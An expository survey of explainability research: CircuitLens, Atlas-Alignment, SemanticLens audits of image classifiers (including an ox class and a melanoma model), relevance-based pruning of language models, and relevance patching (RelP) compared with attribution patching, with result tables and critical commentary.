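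CircuitLens applies PURE's idea to sparse features. Both methods assume that inputs with different meanings activate a unit through different circuits, and both separate the meanings by clustering these circuits. CircuitLens traces contributions further, through several layers and attention heads. *Circuit Insights* doesn't cite PURE, although Samek and Lapuschkin co-authored both papers. It presents circuit-based clustering as an alternative to PRISM's clustering by meaning, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues say ignores the causal mechanisms.

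In one example, a feature in layer 21 had three clusters: anatomical texts, texts with dashes, and medical texts with abbreviations. Texts in the first cluster shared earlier features for arms, joints and bone diseases, and those in the second shared features for dashes. In another example, the algorithm split a feature for colour words into one cluster for white clothing and another for green or black containers, and left a grey mouse and white flowers unassigned. A single cluster would have been better here, and a looser setting produced one. The average number of clusters per feature varied from 1.05 in layer 0 to 4.5 in layer 7, but this depends partly on the setting as well as on how many meanings the features have.

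Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested CircuitLens with a small dataset of 24 million tokens and a large one of 2.3 billion. The scores below are averages over the same ten layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Dataset | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | Small | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens | Small | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | Large | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
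| MaxAct* | Large | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | Public descriptions | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the large dataset, CircuitLens was clearly better than MaxAct* on clarity, somewhat better on responsiveness, and about equal on purity. Golimblevskaia and colleagues call the descriptions from the small dataset competitive, but this holds mainly for clarity, since their responsiveness and purity were well below the baselines'. The researchers also sampled the small dataset from the feature's whole range of activations and the large one from only the strongest, so the effect of dataset size isn't clear.

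No tested version of CircuitLens leaves out the clustering, so the scores don't show how much it contributes. The gain in clarity could come from hiding irrelevant tokens. A direct test of PURE's idea in language models would compare CircuitLens with its own clustering, with PRISM's clustering, and with none.

Faithfulness was between 0.02 and 0.07 for nearly all methods and layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, since other features can compensate for a change to one. The descriptions are therefore more informative about what activates a feature than about what it does. In 2025 and 2026, researchers directly tested how well such features work as parts of a whole circuit, compared with neurons.

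### Moving labels between models

All of these methods have to start again for each new model. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025), also from Fraunhofer HHI, instead labels one model's features and transfers the labels to others. The reference, called a Concept Atlas, is a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B whose features already have descriptions.

They run the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and the new model and record each feature's highest activation on each text. They then use a standard method called Orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that best matches the two sets of activations. This produces a table of how strongly each neuron of the new model corresponds to each labelled feature. The neurons for chess, for example, are those with the highest values for the atlas's chess feature. Adding the chess feature's values to the model's activations while it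 writes can steer it towards chess.

For the atlas feature "Chess-related terminology and figures", the best match in layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B was a neuron that responds to chess moves in notation such as "19.Bxh7+". Puri, Berend and colleagues also ran experiments on versions of GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Ministral. They compared five ways to match activations, and a rotation worked best for both finding and steering concepts. They estimate that it cuts the cost of interpreting a new model by a factor of ten to a hundred.

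The approach relies on different models representing concepts in similar ways. The atlas has no entry for a concept that Gemma lacks, so the method can't name that concept in the new model. Most of the labels came from the MaxAct* descriptions in the FADE study, and any errors in the labels carry over to the new model.

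## 2025: SemanticLens makes a model's components searchable

Before Atlas-Alignment, the Fraunhofer HHI team had applied a similar idea to image classifiers, using an outside model that handles both pictures and text as the reference. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) turn each neuron of a classifier into a point in that model's space. A person can then search the classifier for "watermark" much as they would search a photo library. The preprint appeared in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in August.

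### One vector for each neuron

The outside model is a foundation model, meaning a large model that its developers trained on broad data and that others can reuse. SemanticLens mostly uses versions of CLIP, the model that judged image similarity in the tests of PURE. CLIP also places text in the same space, so a photo of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar vectors. The method makes three links:

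1. From a neuron to images: collect the images that activate the neuron most, and use CRP to crop each one to the part the neuron responded to.
2. From images to a vector: run the crops through the foundation model and average the results.
3. From a prediction to neurons: use CRP to compute each neuron's relevance for the prediction.

The second step gives neuron *k* the vector

$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)$$

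where 𝓔<sub>k</sub> is the set of crops and 𝓕 is the foundation model. On ImageNet, 30 crops per neuron were enough for the average to settle.

Without cropping, a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes would both get a vector for "face", because both respond to photos of faces. The crop removes the parts of the image where the neuron's heatmap is below 1% of its peak. CRP did not yet work for vision transformers, so for those Dreyer and colleagues used the neuron's enlarged activation map instead.

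SemanticLens picks images by activation, although the CRP paper had argued for picking them by relevance. The team's software library, listed on PyPI as *A package for mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI model*, offers both methods.

### Search, describe and compare

To search, a user types a word or supplies a picture, and the foundation model turns it into a vector. The score of a neuron is

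$$a_k=s(\vartheta_{\text{probe}},\vartheta_k)-s(\vartheta_{\varnothing},\vartheta_k)$$

where *s* is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The second term is the neuron's similarity to an empty prompt, such as "an image of" with nothing after it. If a neuron's similarity to "watermark" is 0.24 and its similarity to the empty prompt is 0.18, its score is 0.06.

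Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier. The query "person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The dark-skin neuron also contributed to the class "steel drum", which they flag as a possible fairness problem. Other queries found a neuron for bioluminescence and, for "Hamburg", neurons for harbour scenes. The query "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other text printed over photos. In the CRP study, the researchers had come across such a channel while examining a photo of a safe. With SemanticLens, they can search for these neurons as soon as they suspect that a model relies on watermarks.

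SemanticLens describes a model the same way, with a whole vocabulary in place of one query. Each neuron gets the best-matching label, or none if even the best score is too low. In the last layer of ResNet50v2, 146 of 2,048 neurons got the label "dog", while "insect", "food" and "bird" got between 31 and 34 each. The method also shows which concepts a model may lack. For the class "ox", no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that more training data might help. But a missing label is weaker evidence than a found one, since a network could represent Angus cattle by a combination of neurons, none of which would match the word on its own.

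To compare model *M* with model *N*, SemanticLens finds the most similar neuron in *N* for each neuron in *M* and averages these similarities:

$$S_{M\to N}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\vartheta\in M}\max_{\vartheta'\in N}s(\vartheta,\vartheta')$$

The score depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose *M* has neurons for dogs and birds, and *N* has the same two plus one for cars, whose closest match in *M* has similarity 0.4. Then the score from *M* to *N* is 1, but the score from *N* to *M* is (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8.

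Longer training can change what a network's neurons represent. The original ResNet50 trained for 90 passes through the data, while ResNet50v2, a version of the same network, trained for 600. The original has a neuron for mop-like things that it uses for both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats look like mops. ResNet50v2 has a neuron for Komondors alone.

### Checking the labels

If a label is right, images of the labelled concept should activate the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues therefore had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, make 40 images of every concept in the vocabulary. They average the neuron's activation over the images of each concept and give the label the score

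$$\phi=\frac{A_{\text{label}}-A_{\text{lowest}}}{A_{\text{highest}}-A_{\text{lowest}}}$$

where *A*<sub>label</sub> is the average for the labelled concept, and the other two are the lowest and highest averages in the whole vocabulary.

If a neuron's average activation is 4 on images of its label, 1 on images of the concept that activates it least, and 5 on images of the concept that activates it most, its score is 0.75.

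They compared SemanticLens with two earlier labelling methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, on 200 neurons in the last feature layer of each of five classifiers. The vocabularies came from three datasets: Paco (object parts and attributes), Broden (a broad mix that includes textures and colours) and ImageNet (class names). Two of the classifiers show the pattern:

| Classifier | Method | Paco | Broden | ImageNet |
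|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | Random labels | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | INVERT | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| | SemanticLens | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | Random labels | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | INVERT | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| | SemanticLens | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

SemanticLens did best on Paco for four of the five classifiers, probably because the crops help with small object parts. On Broden it scored lower than CLIP-Dissect for all five. Averaged over all classifiers and vocabularies, with the best settings for each method, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.588 and SemanticLens 0.542. Its labels are about as good as those of earlier methods, so the main reason to use SemanticLens is that researchers can combine the labels with relevance scores.

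### Auditing the class "ox"

An audit asks whether a model relies on the right things. The user writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of spurious ones. For oxen, the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees, carts, watermarks and Indian people, who often appear in photos of ploughing. Each neuron gets its best score against each list:

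$$a_k^{\text{valid}}=\max_{v\in V_{\text{valid}}}\bigl\{s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(\vartheta_{\varnothing},\vartheta_k)\bigr\}$$

The spurious score has the same form. The relevance from CRP shows how much the neuron contributes to predictions of "ox". A highly relevant neuron with a high spurious score is a warning that the model may rely on a spurious concept. A highly relevant neuron that matches neither list needs a closer look.

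In ResNet50v2, neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people were all relevant for "ox", not all of which Dreyer and colleagues had expected. Several neurons matched nothing in the original vocabulary, so the researchers identified them by looking at the example images.

To test whether the spurious cues affected predictions, they generated images that contained the cues but no ox, and measured how well the model's "ox" score separated these from real ox photos. With a single cue, the AUC was above 0.98, so the model rarely confused the two. For images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions for more than half of the images.

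The most convincing result comes from comparison with a second classifier, because it tested a prediction based on the neuron labels that could easily have failed. The audit had found palm-tree neurons relevant in ResNet50v2 but not in VGG-16. As predicted, when the researchers replaced a savanna background with palm trees in the generated images, the "ox" score changed much more in ResNet50v2 than in VGG-16.

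They also audited 26 other ImageNet classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". How serious this is depends on how complete the lists of valid concepts were. The list for "shovel" had about 15 descriptions of blades, handles and finishes, and any relevant neuron whose concept was missing from a list counted against the model.

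### The melanoma audit

The medical example uses a VGG-16 that sorts close-up photos of skin lesions into melanoma and "other". Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues translated each letter into phrases, such as "ragged border" for B, "blue-white veil" for C, "large lesion" for D and "crusty surface" for E. They added phrases for harmless lesions and for known artefacts, including rulers, hairs and band-aids. They used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, for the embeddings.

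| What the neurons detect | Verdict | Class it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | Valid (colour) | Melanoma |
| Irregular streaks | Valid (asymmetry) | Melanoma |
| Regular border | Valid (border) | Other |
| Red skin | Spurious | Other, strongly |
| Blue band-aid | Spurious | Other, strongly |
| Measurement scale bar | Spurious | Melanoma, slightly more than other |

Still photos are a poor basis for judging diameter and evolution, the last two criteria of the ABCDE rule. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded 100 melanoma images for asymmetry, border and colour. They left out evolution, and they left out diameter because most of the images had no scale. A model that treats the mere presence of a ruler as evidence of melanoma is relying on an artefact, but a doctor would need that ruler to judge the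 diameter.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. The quicker one was to prune the spurious neurons, 40 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer. The slower one was to retrain the model after deleting the training images with artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts at random into the rest, so that artefacts were no longer correlated with the diagnosis. Both raised accuracy on clean test images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

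They then tested the models on clean images with added artefacts. They pasted in band-aids and rulers from other photos and blended a reddish colour over the whole image to imitate red skin. Pruning helped only slightly. With the red tint, the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by over 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts.

This is the most informative experiment in the study because it intervenes on the neurons identified by their labels. Removing those 40 neurons did not solve the problem, so other neurons, whose labels did not reveal it, evidently also carried some information about the artefacts. The direction of the red-skin effect is also strange. Red skin counted towards "other" in the relevance scores, so a red tint should have made the model more likely to classify harmless lesions correctly. The tint covers the lesion as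 well as the skin around it, which may explain the difference, but a doctor relying on relevance alone would have expected the wrong kind of error.

The audited model was also an easy case in one respect, because Dreyer and colleagues had trained it with an activation penalty that, by their own measures, tends to make neurons easier to interpret.

### Scoring how interpretable a neuron is

Those measures also use the foundation model's vectors, and they need no vocabulary. Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's example images. With *n* images and vectors *v<sub>i</sub>*,

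$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}s(v_i,v_j)$$

Three images with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a clarity of 0.8.

Redundancy describes a set of *m* neurons. It takes each neuron's similarity to its closest neighbour and averages:

$$I_{\text{red}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\max_{j\neq k}s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j)$$

If neurons A and B have similarity 0.9, and C has similarity 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B, then the similarities of A, B and C to their closest neighbours are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The redundancy is the average of these, 0.7.

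For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits a neuron's example images into two groups and adds up the vectors in each. If the sums are *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, then

$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-s(u_1,u_2)$$

Two groups of images with similarity 0.3 give a polysemanticity score of 0.7. PURE, which has the same first author as SemanticLens, clustered images by the circuit that activated the neuron. SemanticLens clusters them by their foundation-model embeddings, so a neuron that detects a triangular shape in both windmills and dogs' ears would probably score as polysemantic.

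Dreyer and colleagues compared the measures with the judgments of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one study, participants saw three sets of images, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. In the others, they rated how easy it was to see a common theme, or counted the themes. The measures correlated with these judgments at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out study, participants chose correctly 85.6% of the time, while choosing by the foundation model's similarities was correct over 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues caution that people on the platform tend to rush.

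The researchers give the number of participants as over 218, which is also the number of results left after they discarded 88 of 306. In the odd-one-out study, they discarded 49 of 108 results. Some had low accuracy, which is a reasonable ground for exclusion. The researchers also expected participants' confidence to fall as the sets became more similar, and they discarded results where it didn't. Removing people who behave unexpectedly can inflate the remaining correlations. Participants also judged only whether a neuron's top images look alike, so the studies check the measures, not what the neurons do in the network.

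One use of the measures is to compare ways of training. Dreyer and colleagues trained four small classifiers with and without a penalty on the size of activations, the same kind of penalty that the melanoma model had:

| Classifier | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 to 60.2 | 91.5 to 67.0 | 84.4 to 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 to 56.4 | 89.3 to 87.7 | 89.1 to 70.7 |
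| VGG-13 | 41.8 to 52.1 | 83.3 to 83.2 | 81.6 to 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 to 48.0 | 84.8 to 71.8 | 79.1 to 82.8 |

With the penalty, clarity rose in all four, but polysemanticity hardly changed in two of them and redundancy increased in one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the penalty improves interpretability in every respect they measured.

### The aircraft comparison

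Dreyer and colleagues motivate SemanticLens by comparing neural networks with aeroplanes. People trust an aeroplane because engineers built it from parts with known functions and can test each one. A network's neurons acquire their functions during training rather than by design, which leaves a "trust gap". In Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, Samek gives the example of the Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts. Engineers must document each part's function and reliability so that others can check and trust the whole aircraft. SemanticLens is meant to supply the missing documentation for neurons.

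The argument depends on a neuron being a part in the same sense, and polysemantic neurons are the obvious difficulty. Suppose half of a neuron's example images show cats and half show cars, and the vectors for cats and cars are at right angles. The neuron's average vector then has a similarity of 0.71 to each, while a pure cat neuron has a similarity of 1 to "cat". A search for cats ranks the mixed neuron below the pure one, and an audit may give it no label at all. Dreyer and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons in VGG-16 matched their lists poorly. A poor match at least shows that the neuron is unexplained. The problem is worse if all 30 top images show cats and the neuron responds to cars only moderately, because the neuron then gets a clean label and the documentation omits one of its functions.

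Redundancy causes a different problem. Engineers design an aircraft's backup systems and know which one takes over from which, but a network's backups are unplanned, and an audit can miss them, as it did in the pruned melanoma model. The redundancy measure can't reliably find them because it only checks whether neurons respond to similar things. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar in meaning but may have quite different functions in a model that has to tell the two animals apart. Conversely, two neurons could do the same job for a prediction while responding to different-looking things.

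The aircraft engineers in Samek's comparison also document reliability, for which SemanticLens has no counterpart. A label and a relevance score don't show how often a neuron fails to respond to what it supposedly detects, or what the rest of the network does when that happens. The method is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. Finding faults is still valuable, as the palm trees and band-aids show, but an inspector who certifies an aircraft needs evidence that it has no faults.

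The embedding in SemanticLens is automatic, but people wrote the lists, decided which concepts were spurious and inspected the neurons that had no label. The preprint nevertheless describes SemanticLens as "operating without human input", and Fraunhofer HHI (2025), announcing the journal article, says it "functions without human intervention". The phrase on Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, is "minimal human input", which is closer to what happened.

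### Is a labelled network an explained one?

The preprint has "mechanistic" in its title. Sharkey and colleagues say mechanistic interpretability aims to understand the "computational mechanisms" behind a network's capabilities. That requires knowing how the parts interact and having some evidence that the account is right, so a list of labelled parts isn't enough.

SemanticLens does describe interactions, using graphs like those in the CRP study, but for a whole class and with labelled groups of neurons. In the graph for "ox", a neuron for long fur draws on neurons for grass. Dreyer and colleagues infer that the fur neuron detects long-furred animals on grass. They didn't test this, for instance by switching off the grass neurons and checking whether the fur neuron responds less. The preprint also gives the number 179 to both the fur neuron and the neuron for Indian people in the same layer,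 so either one of the numbers is a mistake or a single neuron has both meanings.

The generated ox images and pasted band-aids in the study change the input, which tests whether the model uses a cue but not which neurons carry it. The pruning experiment changes the network, but it removes 40 neurons at once. None of the experiments isolates a single labelled neuron, as activation patching could, to test whether, for example, the palm-tree neuron raises the "ox" score when palm trees appear.

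SemanticLens is therefore best seen as a way to generate mechanistic hypotheses quickly across a whole network. Olah and colleagues went further when they rebuilt their curve detectors by hand, but they did so for only a handful of neurons. An auditor who has to examine thousands needs a way to decide where to look first.

### What the foundation model can't see

The quality of every label depends on the foundation model. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis suffers if this model covers the subject poorly or has learned biases. If WhyLesionCLIP associated rulers with melanoma, for example, a ruler neuron could pass as a valid melanoma neuron, and the audit would miss the error. The choice of model also affects label quality in ordinary cases. With the same settings, the average label score was 0.542 with Mobile-CLIP, a small recent version of CLIP, and 0.491 with a version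 trained on the public LAION dataset.

Some specialised fields have no foundation model. The audited model could embed its own example images instead, but Dreyer and colleagues expect this to give a less orderly space. If a neuron's examples have no recognisable theme, a foundation model won't help. For these cases they suggest applying SemanticLens to sparse autoencoder features, although their own experiments use only neurons.

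Their experiments also cover only images. The preprint leaves text, audio and video to future work, and the developers describe the library on PyPI as being for "large vision models". In the keynote talk *Explainable and Robust Machine Learning*, Samek (2025) listed "Component-Level Understanding of LLMs" among the next steps. Some of the methods needed for this already existed in Berlin by the end of that year, in PRISM's vectors for texts and Atlas-Alignment's search for neurons that match a concept.

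## 2025 to 2026: relevance scores become a tool for finding circuits

In the melanoma audit, the Fraunhofer HHI team used labels to decide which neurons to prune. Researchers can also choose directly from relevance scores, without knowing what the pruned parts detect. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), also from Fraunhofer HHI, does this in language models to make a model smaller, to extract the circuit for one task, and to remove the circuit behind an unwanted behaviour. Two months later, in August 2025, the TU Berlin/BIFOLD team presented relevance patching (RelP), which builds relevance into attribution patching.

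### Pruning by relevance

The procedure is nearly the same for all three purposes:

1. Choose a set of reference texts.
2. Run LRP on each text and record the relevance of every component. A component can be a neuron, an attention head or a single weight. The relevance of a weight is the amount that passes along that connection.
3. Average each component's relevance over the texts.
4. Set the components with the lowest averages to zero.

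The procedure's results depend on the reference texts. With general web text, it identifies components the model rarely needs for anything. With sentences from a single task, it identifies components the model doesn't need for that task, and the remaining components form the circuit.

To test compression, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues zeroed half of the weights in three language models without retraining. They compared LRP with keeping the largest weights and with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations that reach it. Each cell below gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), followed by average accuracy on a set of standard tasks.

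| Method | TinyLlama | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
| Keep the largest weights | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

Wanda, which needs no backward pass, did better than LRP in five of the six comparisons, and the difference in the sixth is within the margin of error. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report that LRP overtakes Wanda when LRP has more reference text. They claim "minimal performance loss" in their abstract, which understates the loss for Llama 3, whose accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points. They also note that current hardware gains less from zeroing scattered weights than from removing whole neurons.

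### A circuit made of weights

Wanda gives a weight a high score if it carries a strong signal, whether or not the signal affects the answer. This works well for compression, because a strong signal usually matters for some text, but it is less suitable for a single task. Suppose a neuron is very active on every sentence about Alice and Bob, but only because it detects proper names, and it doesn't affect which name the model picks. Wanda would keep its weights, while LRP, which starts from the answer, would give them a relevance near zero.

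The team tested this on indirect object identification, the task of completing "Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They generated six sets of 128 such sentences for OPT-125M, a small language model, pruned it step by step, and measured how accurate it remained. A good method can remove a large part of the model before accuracy falls. LRP and Wanda both found much smaller circuits than gradients or activations. LRP's were the smallest when each method ran in its best setting. The ranking depends on the setting because Wanda works best when it prunes the same share of every row of weights, while LRP works best when it ranks all weights in the model together.

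Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues argue that circuits of this kind are easier to interpret than most others, because they consist of weights and don't depend on the input. Olah and colleagues' circuits in InceptionV1 had this advantage too, but those came with an explanation of what each part did. A pruned OPT-125M still has thousands of unlabelled weights. The experiment tests the circuit's faithfulness by showing that the surviving weights are enough for the task, but it doesn't explain how they solve it. The circuit also depends partly on the input, since the reference sentences determined which weights survived.

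### Cutting out toxic replies

To remove an unwanted behaviour, the team computed relevance twice, once on general text and once on prompts that trigger the behaviour, and subtracted:

$$\bar R^{\text{diff}}=\bar R^{\text{general}}-\bar R^{\text{undesired}}$$

They then pruned the components with the lowest difference. Suppose neuron A has a relevance of 0.6 for toxic replies and 0.5 for general text, and neuron B has 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the toxic score from the general score gives −0.1 for A and −0.4 for B, so the method removes B first. A is slightly more relevant than B to toxic replies, but it is also much more relevant to general text.

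In the toxicity experiment, the researchers used 93 prompts to which OPT had given replies that an automatic rating service scored as highly toxic. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in one type of MLP layer, clearly lowered the average toxicity and left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged. In a second experiment, they removed about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, and the model repeated itself less often. Using gradients or Wanda instead gave weaker improvements.

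The effect varied a lot between prompts. The prompt-by-prompt results are for the same 93 prompts used to select the neurons, so held-out prompts would better test whether the method removed toxicity in general.

Perplexity is also a weak check on side effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before answering. Pruning by importance scores computed starting from the answer token destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity. OPT-125M isn't a reasoning model, but the result shows that a model can lose an ability with little change in perplexity. The same study found that importance couldn't be traced to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled each other out.

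### Replacing the gradient in attribution patching

Pruning shows which parts a model can do without, but not what activation patching would find for a single component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed RelP to predict that quickly. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, is a co-author of the RelP paper.

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. RelP keeps the first factor and replaces the second:

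$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\bigl(n_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{original}}\bigr)^{\top}\rho(n)$$

Here ρ(*n*) is the propagation coefficient, the relevance of component *n* per unit of its activation. If a neuron has activation 4 and relevance 2, its coefficient is 0.5. If the patch would lower the activation from 4 to 1, RelP predicts that the output falls by 1.5. AttnLRP had used the same quantity to run LRP as a modified gradient, so RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching.

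The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in a product. In the gated MLP layers of many newer models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the layer's input. For example, if the input is *u*, the two numbers might be *a* = 2*u* and *b* = 3*u*, and their product is *y* = *ab*. At *u* = 1, *a* is 2, *b* is 3 and *y* is 6. Patching *u* to 0 makes *y* 0, so the true change is −6.

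Attribution patching uses the gradient and predicts a change of −12 instead, because raising *u* slightly raises *y* at a rate of 6 through *a* and another 6 through *b*. LRP's half rule halves the gradient at every product, which reduces the total rate from 12 to 6 and gives the correct prediction of −6.

The half rule is not always the better choice, though:

| Patch | True change | Gradient | Half rule |
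|---|---|---|---|
| *u* from 1 to 0 | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| *u* from 1 to 0.5 | −4.5 | −6 | −3 |
| *a* from 2 to 0, *b* stays at 3 | −6 | −6 | −3 |

In the last row, only one factor changes. The output is then just a weighted copy of *a*, so the gradient is exact and the half rule gives half the correct value. Because a patch usually affects the residual stream, it tends to change both factors, but it can change only one if the other doesn't depend on the part of the stream that changed. The second row shows a more general limit. The half rule is exact when the patch sets the input to zero, but activation patching normally copies in a value from another sentence, so how well RelP works on real patches has to be tested by experiment.

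GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models, have no gated layers, and the useful rule for them is the one for the activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. At *x* = −1, the output is about −0.16 and the slope is about −0.08. Patching *x* to 0 raises the output by 0.16, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.08. LRP holds the factor constant at 0.16 and correctly predicts the rise. The gradient has the wrong sign because the curve falls to a minimum between the two points and then rises.

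RelP also treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list Ali and colleagues' rule of constant attention weights as an option, but their experiments used neither that rule nor AttnLRP's rules for attention, and took the ordinary gradient there instead. On GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP therefore differed from attribution patching only in treating the normalisation divisor and a factor in the activation function as constants.

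### The indirect-object test

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about indirect objects. In each pair, the second sentence swapped the two names. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP, rounded to two decimals. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
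|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

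RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking result is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects and RelP's had 0.956. Since GPT-2 has no gated layers, this improvement came entirely from the two constants. The result fits Nanda's earlier account of where attribution patching fails. He blamed normalisation for its errors in the residual stream and found that linear estimates are unstable in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small.

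RelP's gains for attention outputs were small in most models, partly because attribution patching already did well there. In GPT-2 Small, RelP did slightly worse. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that studying attention more closely and choosing rules more carefully could help, which is plausible given that they used no attention rule.

RelP's weakest results were on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model in the table, where its correlations with the true effects were between 0.55 and 0.62. In that model's residual stream, the estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the true effects. Researchers most need fast estimates for large models, so a method that is excellent on GPT-2 but mediocre at seven billion parameters has not yet solved the problem. One large model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause.

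Correlation also ignores scale. If every RelP estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The estimates would rank components correctly but underestimate how much a particular patch will change the output.

### Circuits for subject and verb

The other experiment used sparse features to study subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should continue with "does", not "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier traced the features behind this ability in Pythia-70M using Integrated Gradients along the path from the patched activation to the original one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same sparse autoencoders but replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP.

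They selected the features with the highest scores on 300 sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 100 others. To measure faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. They also measured completeness, which is how well the rest of the model performs when the circuit is ablated. The ideal completeness score is 0, because a complete circuit includes everything that contributes to performance.

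RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten. Its circuits made of neurons were somewhat more faithful. With either method, about 100 sparse features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

The circuits of sparse features also include the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as components. When the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed. The model's handling of subject-verb agreement evidently depends partly on information the autoencoders missed, so the 100 features explain it less completely than they might seem to.

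### Transluce's case for neurons

A second team, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, developed the same method. They write in a footnote that they did so concurrently with the TU Berlin/BIFOLD team and kept the name RelP for simplicity. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the method to argue that circuits can be found without sparse autoencoders.

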